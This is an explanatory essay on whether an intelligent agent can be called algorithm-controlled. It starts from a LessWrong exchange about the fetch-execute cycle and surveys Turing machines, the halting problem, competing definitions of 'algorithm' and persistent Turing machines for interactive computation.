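# Can an Intelligent Agent Be Described as Controlled by an Algorithm?

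## What does it mean to say that an algorithm controls an intelligent agent?

In computer science and much of philosophy, an intelligent agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. An algorithm is a procedure carried out by following fixed rules, such as the school method for long division. Many people who think about artificial intelligence describe an intelligence as an agent whose actions an algorithm determines. Whether this description holds depends a good deal on what the word "algorithm" covers. It seems obvious for a robot or a game-playing program, since a computer chooses the moves by running a program. But the familiar picture of an algorithm is a recipe that starts, goes through its steps and stops, while computers can run for months without finishing, taking in new data the whole time and replacing their own software.

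### The exchange on LessWrong

Most of these difficulties came up in a short argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. It took place in a thread titled "The Irrationality Game", which the user Will_Newsome opened on 3 October 2010. Players posted a belief they held and expected other readers to doubt, along with a rough probability. Readers voted a comment up when they disagreed with it. The thread drew more than 900 comments.

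The argument seems to have started when a commenter claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence, meaning an algorithm that behaves intelligently in many domains without being designed specifically for them. Other participants pointed out that mathematical definitions of a universally intelligent agent already existed. The commenter agreed and narrowed the claim to algorithms that a computer can run efficiently. Someone also asked what "algorithm" meant and why an intelligence should be one. The commenter considered the term standard and quoted Wikipedia's definition at the time, "any sequence of operations that can be simulated by a Turing-complete system". On this view, an intelligence is a goal-oriented agent controlled by such an algorithm.

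A reply turned to the computer on the reader's desk. If a single algorithm controls that machine, its author argued, it has to be the fetch-execute cycle, the fixed loop in which a processor reads the next instruction from memory, carries it out and repeats. The author then raised several objections to treating the cycle as the algorithm in question:

- The cycle may not halt. A processor goes on fetching instructions for as long as it has power, and nothing in the loop itself brings it to an end.
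- The cycle may not be a finite sequence.
- The cycle gives very little information about which problems the computer can solve, because the computer can download code from all over the place.

The author wrote that some people may deny that the cycle is an algorithm, but did not flatly deny it. The reply also mentions two names for such systems, "interaction machine" and "persistent Turing machine", which come from research on machines that keep exchanging data with their surroundings.

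The author then moved from the computer to intelligence, arguing that if an intelligence is a system of this kind, nobody can put a bound on the problems it might solve. At any given time it lacks the programming to solve every problem well, but it can modify the programming it has. This challenges the claim with which the argument seems to have begun, that an intelligence is an algorithm and can handle only a limited number of domains.

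Halting and finiteness bear on whether the cycle counts as an algorithm. The point about downloaded code would stand even if everyone agreed that it does. It would then be true but uninformative to say that an algorithm controls the computer, like saying that a novel consists of letters. The word "single" also rests on an assumption. The commenter had written of "an algorithm", and the person replying took this to mean one algorithm for the entire system and looked for it at the lowest layer. Someone else might have picked the operating system, or the chess program that happens to be running.

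### Agents and goals

In the simplest picture, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes actions that change them. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off. Saying that an algorithm controls an agent means that the algorithm determines what the agent does next, given what the agent has observed. The sensors, the motors and the room are not part of the algorithm.

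Goals are harder to define, but roughly, an agent has a goal if its actions tend to bring about some outcome and adapt as needed to bring it about when circumstances change. Intelligence here means skill at reaching goals with limited knowledge and resources. It doesn't imply any particular goals, so a very capable agent might want something pointless.

The post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* sharpens the notion by comparing two imaginary tic-tac-toe players. One uses the board and the rules to find its move by minimax, which searches the possible continuations for the move with the best result against an opponent who plays optimally. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically, yet only the minimax player seems to pursue a goal. The post attributes this difference to how they generalise. If someone reverses the win condition mid-match,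 the minimax player starts playing for the new condition because it works from the rules, while the table still supplies moves that suit the old one.

The comparison appeals to intuition, and one could object that the table player does have a goal, winning at ordinary tic-tac-toe, and is merely useless at anything else. Whoever is right about goals, the example matters for the LessWrong description because looking up a move in a table is also an algorithm. An algorithm therefore controls both players, so "goal-oriented" has to add something that "controlled by an algorithm" leaves open. The example also shows that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, since nobody could tell from a record of ordinary games which player had produced it.

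### Turing machines and what they can simulate

Wikipedia's definition uses the term "Turing-complete", which is defined in terms of a device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. Turing started with a person calculating by rote on paper and removed everything inessential. The result, called a Turing machine, is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, which it reads, writes and moves along one cell at a time.

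Each cell of the tape holds one symbol from a finite alphabet that includes a blank. The machine's head sits over one cell, and the machine is always in one of finitely many states. The state takes the place of the human calculator's state of mind. At each step the machine reads the symbol under its head and finds the line of the table that matches this symbol and the current state. That line specifies which symbol to write, which way to move the head and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a final state.

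Two lines are enough for a machine that adds one to a number in tally marks:

| Current state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | right | A |
| A | blank | 1 | right | halt |

Suppose this machine starts in state A on the leftmost mark of 111. The upper line applies three times, and each time the machine leaves the 1 as it is and moves right. At the fourth step it reads a blank, so the lower line applies, and the machine writes a 1 and halts. The tape now holds 1111. On a row of *n* marks the machine takes *n* + 1 steps.

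If we replace "halt" in the lower line with "A", the machine still passes over the marks and fills in the first blank, but then it moves on to the next blank, fills that in too, and goes on printing 1s forever. The table is the same length as before.

Such a table can be written as a string of symbols and put on the tape of another machine. Turing used this to design a universal machine, a Turing machine with a fixed table that reads the description of any other Turing machine and does what that machine would do. Its tape holds the description, the other machine's data, and a note of that machine's current state and head position. The universal machine looks up the symbol under the simulated head, finds the matching line in the description, makes the change that line specifies, updates its note, and repeats the process.

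An ordinary computer works similarly, with fixed circuits and a program stored in memory with the data. Strictly speaking, no such computer matches a machine with an unlimited tape, because its memory has a fixed size and it can therefore be in only finitely many states. Computer scientists usually set this limit aside by assuming that one could always add more memory. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine, given enough memory and time, and nearly all programming languages are Turing-complete.

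The definition that the commenter quoted has a small gap if read literally. A Turing-complete system must be able to do everything that Turing machines do, but it may also do more, and mathematicians have defined imaginary machines that do. The commenter presumably had an ordinary computer in mind. In that case an algorithm is anything that some Turing machine can carry out step by step, even if it never halts. The altered machine above qualifies, because a universal machine can imitate it, and the imitation also goes on forever. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used a stricter definition, which required an algorithm always to stop after finitely many steps.

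A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right value on every input. Adding one is computable, as the two-line table shows. So is the function from tic-tac-toe positions to good moves, which the minimax player and the table player compute by different algorithms.

Turing machines matter here because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can work out whatever a person could work out by mechanically following fixed rules. The thesis does not by itself imply that everything intelligent follows rules, so a defender of the LessWrong description needs some further reason to think that an agent's behaviour comes from a rule-following procedure.

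### The halting problem

Some Turing machines halt on a given input and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, from a description of any machine and an input, whether that machine halts on that input. No single Turing machine can do this for every machine and input while always halting with the correct answer.

Suppose one did, and call it H. Adding a few rules to H gives another machine, D, which takes the description of a machine M and uses H to determine whether M halts when given its own description. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs for ever", D halts. Now give D its own description as input. If D halts, H must have output "halts", but that output sends D into the loop, so D does not halt. If D runs for ever, H must have output "runs for ever", but that output makes D halt. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

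Turing's 1936 theorem addressed a slightly different question from the halting problem. His machines printed the digits of numbers, and those that worked properly went on printing for ever. He called a machine "circular" if it got stuck and printed only finitely many digits, and he proved that no machine can detect the circular ones in general. Later writers restated the result in terms of halting.

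The theorem rules out a single method that works for every machine, but many individual cases are easy. The two-line machine above clearly halts on every row of marks, and the altered version clearly never does. If a machine does halt, running it for long enough will confirm this. There is no general way to confirm that a machine never halts, because one that has run for a billion steps may still stop at the next. The LessWrong reply says that the fetch-execute cycle "may not halt", and "may" is the right word. If a computer with unlimited memory can run any program, no general test can separate the programs that finish from those that do not.

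### What has to be finite

The objection about a "finite sequence" is harder to interpret, because finiteness can belong to three different things. One is the text of the program, meaning the rule table or the list of instructions. Another is the input, the data that the machine receives. The third is the run, the series of steps that the machine actually takes. They vary separately, as some small cases show:

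| Procedure | Text | Input | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to a row of tally marks | finite | finite | finite |
| Print 1s for ever | finite | finite | infinite |
| Keep a running total of numbers that never stop arriving | finite | infinite | infinite |
| Read an endless stream of digits and stop at the first 7 | finite | infinite | finite, if a 7 turns up |
| Find the answer to a question in an endless list of answers | infinite | finite | finite |

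The endless list is the exception, and it shows why it matters that an algorithm is a finite text. Suppose the list has one line for every pair of machine and input, stating correctly whether that machine halts on that input. One could settle any case in finitely many steps by going down the list to its line. An infinite text would therefore "solve" the halting problem, along with any other problem whose questions can be numbered. The proof above does not apply to the list, because a machine D that contained it would have no finite description to write on a tape. If infinite texts counted as algorithms, saying that an agent has one would exclude almost nothing.

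The fetch-execute cycle can be written on one line as "fetch, execute and repeat", and even a full account of what a processor does with each kind of instruction fits in a manual of finite length. Nothing in the reply suggests that this text is infinite. The reply's claim that the cycle may not halt means that the run may be infinite.

"May not be a finite sequence" could refer to the operations a machine performs, the instructions as written, or the input. The word "sequence" echoes Wikipedia's "sequence of operations", which could mean either of the first two. If the remark refers to the operations performed, it repeats the objection about halting, since a run that never halts is an infinite sequence of steps. If it refers to the written instructions, it is hard to reconcile with a loop that fits on one line. It may also refer to the input, since a computer on a network receives keystrokes,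 messages and files with no last item. The author's mention of interaction machines supports this reading, because continuing input is what distinguishes those machines. The author most likely means that the run may not be finite, and probably that the input may not be either, without disputing that the written instructions are finite.

It is hard to say whether downloaded code is part of a computer's text or part of its input. The processor runs a fixed loop that reads instructions from memory, so a newly installed chess program is input to that loop like any other. To the person who installed it, the same file is a program, and it explains why the computer can now play chess. If we count the file as input, the computer's text stays short and fixed but reveals almost nothing about what the computer can do. If we count it as text, the text becomes informative, but it changes with every download,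 and nobody can write out in advance everything it may come to contain. A universal machine is a smaller example of the same problem. Someone could study its rule table for years without learning whether it will next add two numbers or play tic-tac-toe, because that depends on the description placed on its tape.

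## What is an algorithm, and must it halt?

The fetch-execute cycle is an algorithm under some standard definitions but not others, because the people who wrote them wanted different things from a procedure. In one case they wanted an endless string of digits, and in most of the others they wanted a finished answer.

### Euclid's algorithm

The word comes from the name of al-Khwārizmī, a Persian mathematician of the ninth century, and for a long time it meant arithmetic with Arabic numerals. By 1950, Donald Knuth writes in the textbook that InformIT's *The Art of Computer Programming* page reproduces in part, people mostly associated it with a single procedure, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. Divide the larger number by the smaller and note the remainder. If the remainder is zero, the number you divided by is the answer. Otherwise repeat with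 that number and the remainder. For 252 and 105 this gives:

252 = 2 × 105 + 42

105 = 2 × 42 + 21

42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The procedure halts after three divisions, and the answer is 21. It halts on every other pair too, because each remainder is a whole number smaller than the one before, and none can be less than zero. A run that starts from 105 takes at most 105 divisions.

Euclid also described a version for the lengths of lines, which is not guaranteed to halt. For example, the side of a square fits into its diagonal once, with a piece left over. That piece fits into the side twice and leaves a smaller piece, and from then on every piece fits twice into the one before it and leaves a smaller one. The remainder never reaches zero, because no length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal. Whether the same instructions halt therefore depends on what they are applied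 to.

### Four definitions

*On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defines a computable sequence of digits, not the word "algorithm". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry notes that the machines were meant for computing real numbers, whose expansions generally have no last digit. The machines print two kinds of symbol, the digits of the answer and rough notes. A machine is circular if it prints only finitely many digits, either because it reaches a position from which it has no possible move or because it keeps moving and making notes without adding another digit. All other machines are circle-free, and a sequence is computable if a circle-free machine prints it.

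A machine that halts is therefore circular. On a blank tape, the two-line machine that adds a tally mark prints a single 1 and stops, so it fails by the 1936 standard. The altered version, which prints 1s for ever, is satisfactory. Most later writers required the opposite, but a method for computing a number's digits can be put into either form. To find the hundredth digit with a procedure that halts, one can run a circle-free machine until it has printed a hundred digits and then switch it off. Conversely, a procedure that halts with the right digit for every position can be made to print digits endlessly by running it for the first position, then the second, and so on.

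In 1943, the American logician Stephen Kleene stated the thesis that every function of whole numbers that a person can effectively calculate is "general recursive", meaning that it can be built from a few very simple functions by a few fixed operations. In his 1952 textbook, he presented this thesis and its converse together as the exact definition of an algorithm for such functions.

One of those operations is an open-ended search for the smallest number that meets some condition. To find the square root of 49, for example, one can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number's square is 49, which happens at 7. The same search for 50 never ends. Kleene therefore allowed partial functions, which have a value for some inputs and none for others, and proved that the partial functions built this way are exactly those that Turing machines compute. In this theory, a run that never ends means that the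 function has no value at that input. Kleene used the word "algorithm" more narrowly, for a method that answers every question in a given class.

In 1954 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Markov Jr. informally defined an algorithm by three features: definiteness, meaning that the prescription leaves nothing to choice; generality, meaning that the starting data can vary; and conclusiveness, meaning that the procedure eventually reaches the desired result "with proper initial data". His formal version, the normal algorithm, is a list of rules for replacing one piece of text with another, some of which may carry a mark that ends the process. Suppose the only rule is to replace *a* with *aa*, and it carries no such mark. Given the word *b*, the process stops at once because there is nothing to replace, but given *a*, it never stops. The rule list is still a normal algorithm, even though it gives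 no result for *a*.

Knuth is the strictest of the four. The current edition of the first volume, the third, lists five features:

- Finiteness. An algorithm "must always terminate after a finite number of steps".
- Definiteness. The text specifies every step precisely enough to leave no doubt about what to do.
- Input. There are zero or more inputs, which the algorithm receives before it begins or "dynamically as the algorithm runs".
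- Output. There are one or more outputs, and they stand in a specified relation to the inputs.
- Effectiveness. Someone with pencil and paper could in principle do each operation exactly and in a finite time.

Knuth calls a procedure that has every feature of an algorithm except finiteness a "computational method". His two examples are Euclid's construction with lines, which does not terminate when the lines have no common measure, and a "reactive process, which continually interacts with its environment". The second example fairly describes a desktop computer. Knuth's wording about input allows an algorithm to receive data during its run, so the reactive process is disqualified because it never ends, not because it interacts with its environment.

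Knuth's formal definition of a computational method has four parts: a set *Q* of states, a set *I* of input states and a set *Ω* of output states, both contained in *Q*, and a rule *f* that gives the next state for each state. Starting from an input *x*, the computation goes through *x*, *f*(*x*), *f*(*f*(*x*)) and so on, and it terminates when it first reaches a state in *Ω*. For Euclid's algorithm, a state records the two numbers, the current remainder and the next step, and an output state contains just the answer. The rule leaves output states unchanged, so the sequence of states is endless even if the computation terminates, with the output state repeating forever. A computational method is an algorithm if it terminates from every state in *I*.

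### Wikipedia's changing wording

The Wikipedia article that the LessWrong commenter relied on has gone back and forth on whether an algorithm must halt. Schools Wikipedia's *Algorithm* (2007), a copy selected for schools, opens with a definition under which an algorithm "will terminate in a defined end-state". By June 2009 the article included the sentence about Turing-complete systems and was neutral about halting, noting that some people count a program as an algorithm only if it stops eventually. The article was roughly the same when the commenter quoted it in October 2010, and Wikipedia (2015) still included the sentence about Turing-complete systems. One version between 2007 and the present added that infinite loops may sometimes prove desirable. The present article states that, in general, "a program is an algorithm only if it stops eventually".

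So the commenter quoted the article accurately, and someone who looked the word up in 2007 or today would have come away with a definition that excludes the fetch-execute cycle. The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | What the procedure should deliver | What a run without end means |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1936 | an endless sequence of digits | success, provided the digits keep coming |
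| Kleene, 1952 | the value of a function | the function has no value for that input |
| Markov, 1954 | the desired result | failure, if the starting data were proper |
| Knuth, third edition | an output related to the input | the procedure is a computational method |
| Wikipedia's sentence, 2010 | nothing in particular | nothing, provided a Turing-complete system can simulate it |

A finite, deterministic procedure that takes its input at the start, halts and gives an output is usually called a classical algorithm. Every account except Turing's counts such a procedure as an algorithm, and Turing was defining something else. People disagree about which other procedures count as algorithms.

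### A search that never ends

In Euclid's algorithm it is easy to see why the run must end. Sometimes nobody can tell, even when the text is short and every step is clear. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when the exponent *n* is 3 or more. The following procedure looks for a counterexample:

1. Start with the total 6.
2. Go through every way of writing the total as *x* + *y* + *z* + *n*, with *x*, *y* and *z* at least 1 and *n* at least 3.
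3. If *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* in any of these cases, print the four numbers and halt.
4. Otherwise raise the total by 1 and return to step 2.

A program can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, for which xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. It checks the cases in order of the total x + y + z + n. There is one case with total 6, four with total 7 and ten with total 8. Each total takes a finite amount of arithmetic, and every counterexample has a total, so the search would eventually reach any counterexample that existed. One case with total 26 misses by only 1, since 6³ + 8³ = 728 and 9³ = 729.

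Pierre de Fermat wrote down the claim in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, with Richard Taylor's help on one step. The proof established that the search never halts, so the search is a computational method and not an algorithm in Knuth's sense. That was already true in 1990, but nobody knew it yet. A programmer could have checked that every step was definite and effective by reading the text, but it took more than three centuries of mathematics to settle whether the procedure was finite.

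Squeezing the search into one step would only replace a long chain of easy steps that may never end with a single step that nobody knows how to carry out. Knuth considers an instruction of the form "if 4 is the largest exponent for which a certain equation has a solution, go to step E4", where the equation resembles Fermat's with one more term on the left. The instruction's meaning is clear, but it is not effective unless someone has an algorithm for finding out whether the condition holds.

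The difficulty of telling whether a program halts does not make Knuth's definition defective, since a number can be prime without anyone knowing it. But a standard test can determine whether any given number is prime, while Turing's theorem rules out a general test for halting. No routine inspection can therefore always determine whether a program is an algorithm in Knuth's sense.

### Why not admit only programs that halt?

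Some programming languages avoid this problem by making endless runs impossible. One can prove in a few lines that any such language leaves out some functions that a halting program could compute.

A function is total if it has a value for every input. Suppose there were a computable list *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of all the total computable functions of one whole number. "Computable list" means that one machine can take any *n* and *k* and work out *fₙ*(*k*). Now define a new function:

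*g*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1

If the list began with *f*₀(*n*) = 5, *f*₁(*n*) = 2*n* and *f*₂(*n*) = *n*², then *g*(0) would be 6, *g*(1) would be 3 and *g*(2) would be 5. The new function *g* differs from each *fₙ* at *n*, so it is not on the list. Yet *g* is total, because every *fₙ* is, and it is computable, because one can run the *n*th function on *n* and add 1. The list is therefore missing a total computable function. Adding *g* gives a new list, to which the same argument applies.

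If every legal program in a language halts, and a machine can recognise the legal programs and run them, then that machine provides just such a list. The language must therefore miss some total computable function. The primitive recursive functions are a well-known case. Roughly, they are what one can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Addition, multiplication, powers and nearly all everyday arithmetic belong to this class. In the 1920s Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that does not. In a version that is now standard, it has three rules:

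*A*(0, *n*) = *n* + 1

*A*(*m* + 1, 0) = *A*(*m*, 1)

*A*(*m* + 1, *n* + 1) = *A*(*m*, *A*(*m* + 1, *n*))

Each use of the rules lowers the first number, or keeps it the same and lowers the second, so the calculation always ends. But the values grow faster than those of any primitive recursive function. *A*(2, *n*) is 2*n* + 3, while *A*(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

A more generous policy would accept any program that comes with a proof that it halts. The same argument applies if the proofs must all belong to one fixed, reliable system. A machine can generate every proof in the system and so list the programs proved to halt, but no program on that list computes the *g* built from it. Whichever such system is chosen, some programs halt on every input even though the system cannot prove it.

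Allowing partial functions, which may have no value for some inputs, makes it possible to list every computable function. Every Turing machine has a finite description, so we can number them all. Let *φₙ* be the function that machine *n* computes, and define *g*(*n*) as *φₙ*(*n*) + 1 wherever *φₙ*(*n*) exists. Since *g* is also computable, it is on the list at some number *k*. If *φₖ*(*k*) had a value, it would equal itself plus 1, which is impossible, so machine *k* never halts on input *k*. A language that can express every computable function must therefore include programs that run forever.

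Some partial computable functions cannot be made total and computable by filling in the missing values. Subtraction of whole numbers has no value for 6 − 7 if negative numbers are not allowed, but a programmer can have the machine return 0 or an error message in such cases. No program can fill in all the missing values of the function *g* just defined. Suppose that a total computable function *h* agreed with *g* wherever *g* has a value. It would have some number *j* on the list, and since *h* is total, *φⱼ*(*j*) has a value. Then *g*(*j*) is that value plus 1, so *h* disagrees with *g* at *j*. This is a good reason for theorists to study programs in general and treat those that always halt as a special case. Knuth need not change his definition of "algorithm", but a theory of programs cannot cover only the algorithms that fit it.

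### What simulation leaves out

Wikipedia's old definition avoided the question of halting by requiring only that a Turing-complete system can simulate the operations. Of the three authors it cited in support, Marvin Minsky and Yuri Gurevich had made a weaker claim, that a Turing machine can carry out or simulate every algorithm. Only John Savage had defined an algorithm as a process that a Turing machine specifies. The weaker claim doesn't define an algorithm, just as knowing that any recipe can be written in French doesn't tell anyone what a recipe is. The current article makes only the weaker claim, that any Turing-complete model can compute any algorithm.

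What the simulation test does pin down is a class of functions. All the usual Turing-complete systems compute the same partial functions, so it makes no difference to the class which of them one chooses. As the two tic-tac-toe players showed, an algorithm is something more specific than the function it computes. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21 by whatever route one arrives at it, and there are several:

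| Procedure | Work needed for 252 and 105 |
|---|---|
| Divide repeatedly and keep the remainder | 3 divisions |
| Subtract the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal | 5 subtractions |
| Try 105, 104, 103 and so on until a number divides both | 85 candidates |

Most people would call these three different algorithms, but a definition based only on results would make them the same. (It is harder to say when two programs count as the same algorithm, a question that comes up again with programs that change.) Simulating a procedure also tends to destroy its structure. In Euclid's algorithm, a division is one step. A Turing machine that imitates it has to move its head back and forth over the digits, perhaps hundreds of times, and nothing in the record of its moves marks where one division ends and the next begins. Someone watching the machine would see it reach the right answer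 but learn very little about how the algorithm works.

### Gurevich's postulates

Gurevich, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, tried to state directly what a step-by-step procedure is. *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms* (2000) proposed three postulates for sequential algorithms, which do a limited amount of work in each step.

The first postulate, sequential time, is that the algorithm has a set of states, some of which are initial, and a rule that takes each state to the next. This is close to Knuth's *Q*, *I* and *f*, without his output states.

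The second, abstract state, defines a state as a collection of objects together with named operations and relations on them. For Euclid's algorithm, the objects are whole numbers, the operations include taking a remainder, and the names *m* and *n* stand for the two current numbers. All states use the same finite set of names, and a step may change what the names refer to but not which objects there are. The algorithm also must not depend on what the objects are made of. If two states have the same structure, the algorithm makes corresponding changes in both, so writing the numbers in decimal or binary makes no difference.

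Bounded exploration, the third postulate, limits how much of the state a single step can depend on. The values of a finite set of expressions, the same set for every state, must determine what changes. In Euclid's algorithm these expressions are *m*, *n*, 0 and the remainder of *m* divided by *n*. If two states agree on the values of these expressions, the algorithm makes the same changes in both.

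Gurevich then proved that these conditions describe the programs of a simple kind of machine, the sequential abstract state machine. Its programs consist of assignments, "if" conditions and groups of assignments that happen simultaneously. Euclid's algorithm, for example, becomes one rule:

If *n* = 0, set the output to *m*. Otherwise, simultaneously set *m* to *n* and *n* to the remainder of *m* divided by *n*.

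With inputs 252 and 105, the pair (*m*, *n*) goes to (105, 42), (42, 21) and (21, 0), and then the output becomes 21. The theorem is that every procedure satisfying the three postulates has a machine of this kind with the same states, the same initial states and the same next state from each state. The machine therefore matches the procedure step for step, much more closely than a Turing machine simulating it would.

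The proof starts by supposing that a step's change involves an object that none of the chosen expressions refers to. If we replace that object throughout the state with a new one that plays the same role, the expressions keep their values. By bounded exploration, the algorithm must then make the same change as before, but that change involves an object no longer in the state. This is impossible, so every change involves only objects that the expressions refer to, and it can be written as an assignment. A finite set of expressions also allows only finitely many patterns of which are equal to which, so finitely many "if" conditions cover all the states. The proof therefore derives the finite text that other definitions assume.

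The postulates do not require a run to end. They include neither a final state nor an output, and the first gives every state a successor. The program "set *n* to *n* + 1" satisfies all three postulates and counts forever. Gurevich's sequential algorithms therefore include some that never finish, which Knuth would call computational methods.

In another respect, the postulates are looser than one might expect. Reisig's *The Expressive Power of Abstract-State Machines* emphasises that any mathematical structure may serve as a state, so the class of algorithms extends far beyond what computers can do. A state could include an operation that correctly answers any halting problem, and an algorithm could then use that operation in a single step. The initial state would then contain the infinite list of answers that cannot fit in a finite program text. Knuth's quadruple has the same gap, and Knuth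 points out that effectiveness requires further restrictions on the states and the rule. In later work, Nachum Dershowitz and Gurevich closed the gap with a fourth postulate, which limits the operations available at the start to plainly computable ones.

The three postulates are best understood as describing what it is to proceed step by step, given some basic operations. They are not meant to cover everything people call an algorithm. In a later talk, *What is an Algorithm?*, Gurevich (2016) argued that nobody can answer the title question in full generality because the notion is still evolving, and that sequential algorithms are one kind mature enough to be analyzed this way.

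### Where this leaves the fetch-execute cycle

The cycle has a finite text and definite steps, and one pass through it always ends. It is a sequential algorithm in Gurevich's sense, as long as nothing from outside interferes between steps. It also meets Wikipedia's 2010 definition of an algorithm. For Knuth, the answer depends on what the computer's memory may contain at the start, which the LessWrong exchange did not mention.

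Whether a computer's fetch-execute cycle is an algorithm depends on which initial states we admit. An exercise in Knuth's textbook suggests treating an entire computer as a computational method, with every possible content of the memory and registers as a state and a single machine action as the rule *f*. The initial states contain both the program and its data. If we admit only initial states in which the memory holds Euclid's algorithm and two positive whole numbers, the computer always reaches an output state, and the cycle is an algorithm by Knuth's strict standard. If we admit any program, some runs never end, and the same cycle on the same hardware is only a computational method.

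To that extent, the objection about halting is a matter of definition. A defender of the LessWrong description could replace "algorithm" with "computational method" and keep the claim about control, because the rule *f* determines the next state whether or not the run ever ends. For example, Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's theorem showed that the search for a counterexample would never halt, but the program still controls that search.

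Changing the word leaves open how a procedure that never halts can produce output or receive input. In Knuth's formal definition, a run produces output only by reaching an output state, so a run that never ends has no output. Under this definition, a computer that has handled airline bookings for ten years without stopping has produced no more output than one that has spent ten years in an empty loop. Turing's 1936 machines print digits as they run, so one can judge them by what they have printed so far. But they start with a blank tape and receive no input afterwards, whereas a booking system needs to receive bookings while it runs. Knuth's informal definition allows input during the run, but his formal rule *f* does not, because each state depends only on the one before. Gurevich's first treatment also leaves out the environment, although the same paper later extends the analysis to algorithms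 that interact with their environments.

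## What is an algorithm that keeps taking input and never halts?

An interactive algorithm, such as the one a booking system follows, is a finite procedure that alternates between taking input and giving output, possibly forever. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have proposed exact definitions that fit such procedures.

### The persistent Turing machine

The LessWrong reply mentioned persistent Turing machines, which run one ordinary computation per input and keep a work tape from each computation to the next. *Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (Goldin and Wegner, 1998) introduced them and argued that they are more expressive than ordinary Turing machines. *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (Goldin, Smolka and colleagues, 2004) developed the theory further.

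The machine has three tapes. It can only read the input tape and only write on the output tape, but it can do both on the work tape, which starts out blank. An exchange begins when a string arrives on the input tape. The machine starts in its initial state with a blank output tape and runs until it halts. Its reply is whatever is then on the output tape. When the next string arrives, the machine goes back to its initial state and the output tape is blank again, but the work tape still holds what the machine left there. Each exchange is called a macrostep, however many ordinary steps it takes.

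A machine that keeps a running balance needs just one number on its work tape. It replies to each request with the new balance, or with "refused" if a withdrawal would take the balance below zero:

| Input | Work tape before | Output | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| deposit 50 | blank (counts as 0) | 50 | 50 |
| withdraw 60 | 50 | refused | 50 |
| deposit 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| withdraw 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 |

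Each request occurs twice and gets a different output the second time, so no function from single requests to outputs describes this machine. Its rule table never changed, though. The request *i* and the work tape *w* together determine the output *o* and the new work tape *w′*:

*f*(*i*, *w*) = (*o*, *w′*)

For example, *f*(withdraw 60, 50) = (refused, 50), while *f*(withdraw 60, 100) = (40, 40). A classical algorithm can compute this *f*, since each macrostep starts with all its data, halts and gives an output. The machine differs from a classical algorithm only in that each *w′* becomes the *w* of the next macrostep.

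The complete record of what the machine does is a stream, an endless sequence of input-output pairs. Here it begins (deposit 50, 50), (withdraw 60, refused), (deposit 50, 100), (withdraw 60, 40). In a workshop paper with the same title as the 2004 article, Goldin, Smolka and Wegner (2001) defined which streams are possible from a given work tape *w*. The first pair must come from a macrostep that turns *w* into some *w′*, and the rest must be a stream possible from *w′*. This definition refers to itself but, unlike Ackermann's rules, never reaches a simplest case. It doesn't need one, because it is a condition that each pair must meet in turn rather than a method for calculating a final value.

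The work tape affects which streams a machine can produce. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner gave the example of a latch, which replies to the first string with 1 and to each later string with the first bit of the string before it. If the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, the outputs are 1, 1, 0, 0. A machine whose work tape is wiped before every macrostep cannot produce exactly the same streams as the latch. To match these outputs, it would have to reply to 0 with 0 in the third macrostep. But it starts every macrostep in the same condition, so it could also reply to 0 with 0 in the first, where the latch always replies with 1. By contrast, a machine that squares each number it receives would produce the same streams even if its tape were wiped before every macrostep.

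The same paper shows that two machines can have the same finite runs but different endless ones. The first machine makes a free choice in its first macrostep. It either prints 1 in every macrostep for ever, or picks a whole number, prints that many 1s and then prints only 0s. The second machine has only the second option. Since the number can be as large as you like, both machines can produce the same finite records, and no amount of watching would tell them apart. Yet only the first can print 1s for ever. A definition that covered only finite runs would count them as the same.

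Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, named single-user databases and intelligent agents among the things these machines naturally model. For an agent, inputs correspond to observations and outputs to actions, and the work tape holds whatever the agent has retained from its past.

### When one macrostep fails to halt

Suppose the balance machine has a bug that sends it into an endless loop whenever a withdrawal would leave exactly 40. It answers the first three requests as before but never replies to the fourth. To keep the stream endless, Goldin, Smolka and Wegner put the machine into a divergence state that it can never leave. They write τ as its output for the failed request and every later one, so the outputs become 50, refused, 100, τ, τ and so on.

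No machine prints this τ. To do so reliably, it would have to detect that its own computation will never halt, and Turing's theorem rules out a general method for that. A customer at the terminal would keep waiting. In a 2015 bachelor's thesis, *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, Erkens objects to the divergence state for a similar reason. Including it makes it impossible, in general, to compute a diagram of the machine's states and the moves between them. Erkens prefers a rival model, the reactive Turing machine, which exchanges single symbols while it computes. The objection counts against using the divergence state to predict what a machine will do, but the state seems harmless as a mathematician's label for a failed reply.

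### Inputs that arrive over time

In *Formalizing the Notions of Non-Interactive and Interactive Algorithms*, Middelburg (2025) starts with the problems that algorithms solve. A classical problem pairs each input with its correct outputs, while an interactive problem pairs sequences of inputs, which may be infinite, with correct sequences of outputs.

The pairing has to be causal, so that early outputs cannot depend on later inputs. If two input sequences agree on their first *n* values, then for any correct output sequence for one, the other must have a correct output sequence with the same first *n* outputs. "Reply to each number with the one before it, and to the first with 0" meets this condition. "Reply to each number with the one that comes next" does not, because the sequences 5, 7, … and 5, 9, … agree on their first value but require different first outputs, 7 and 9.

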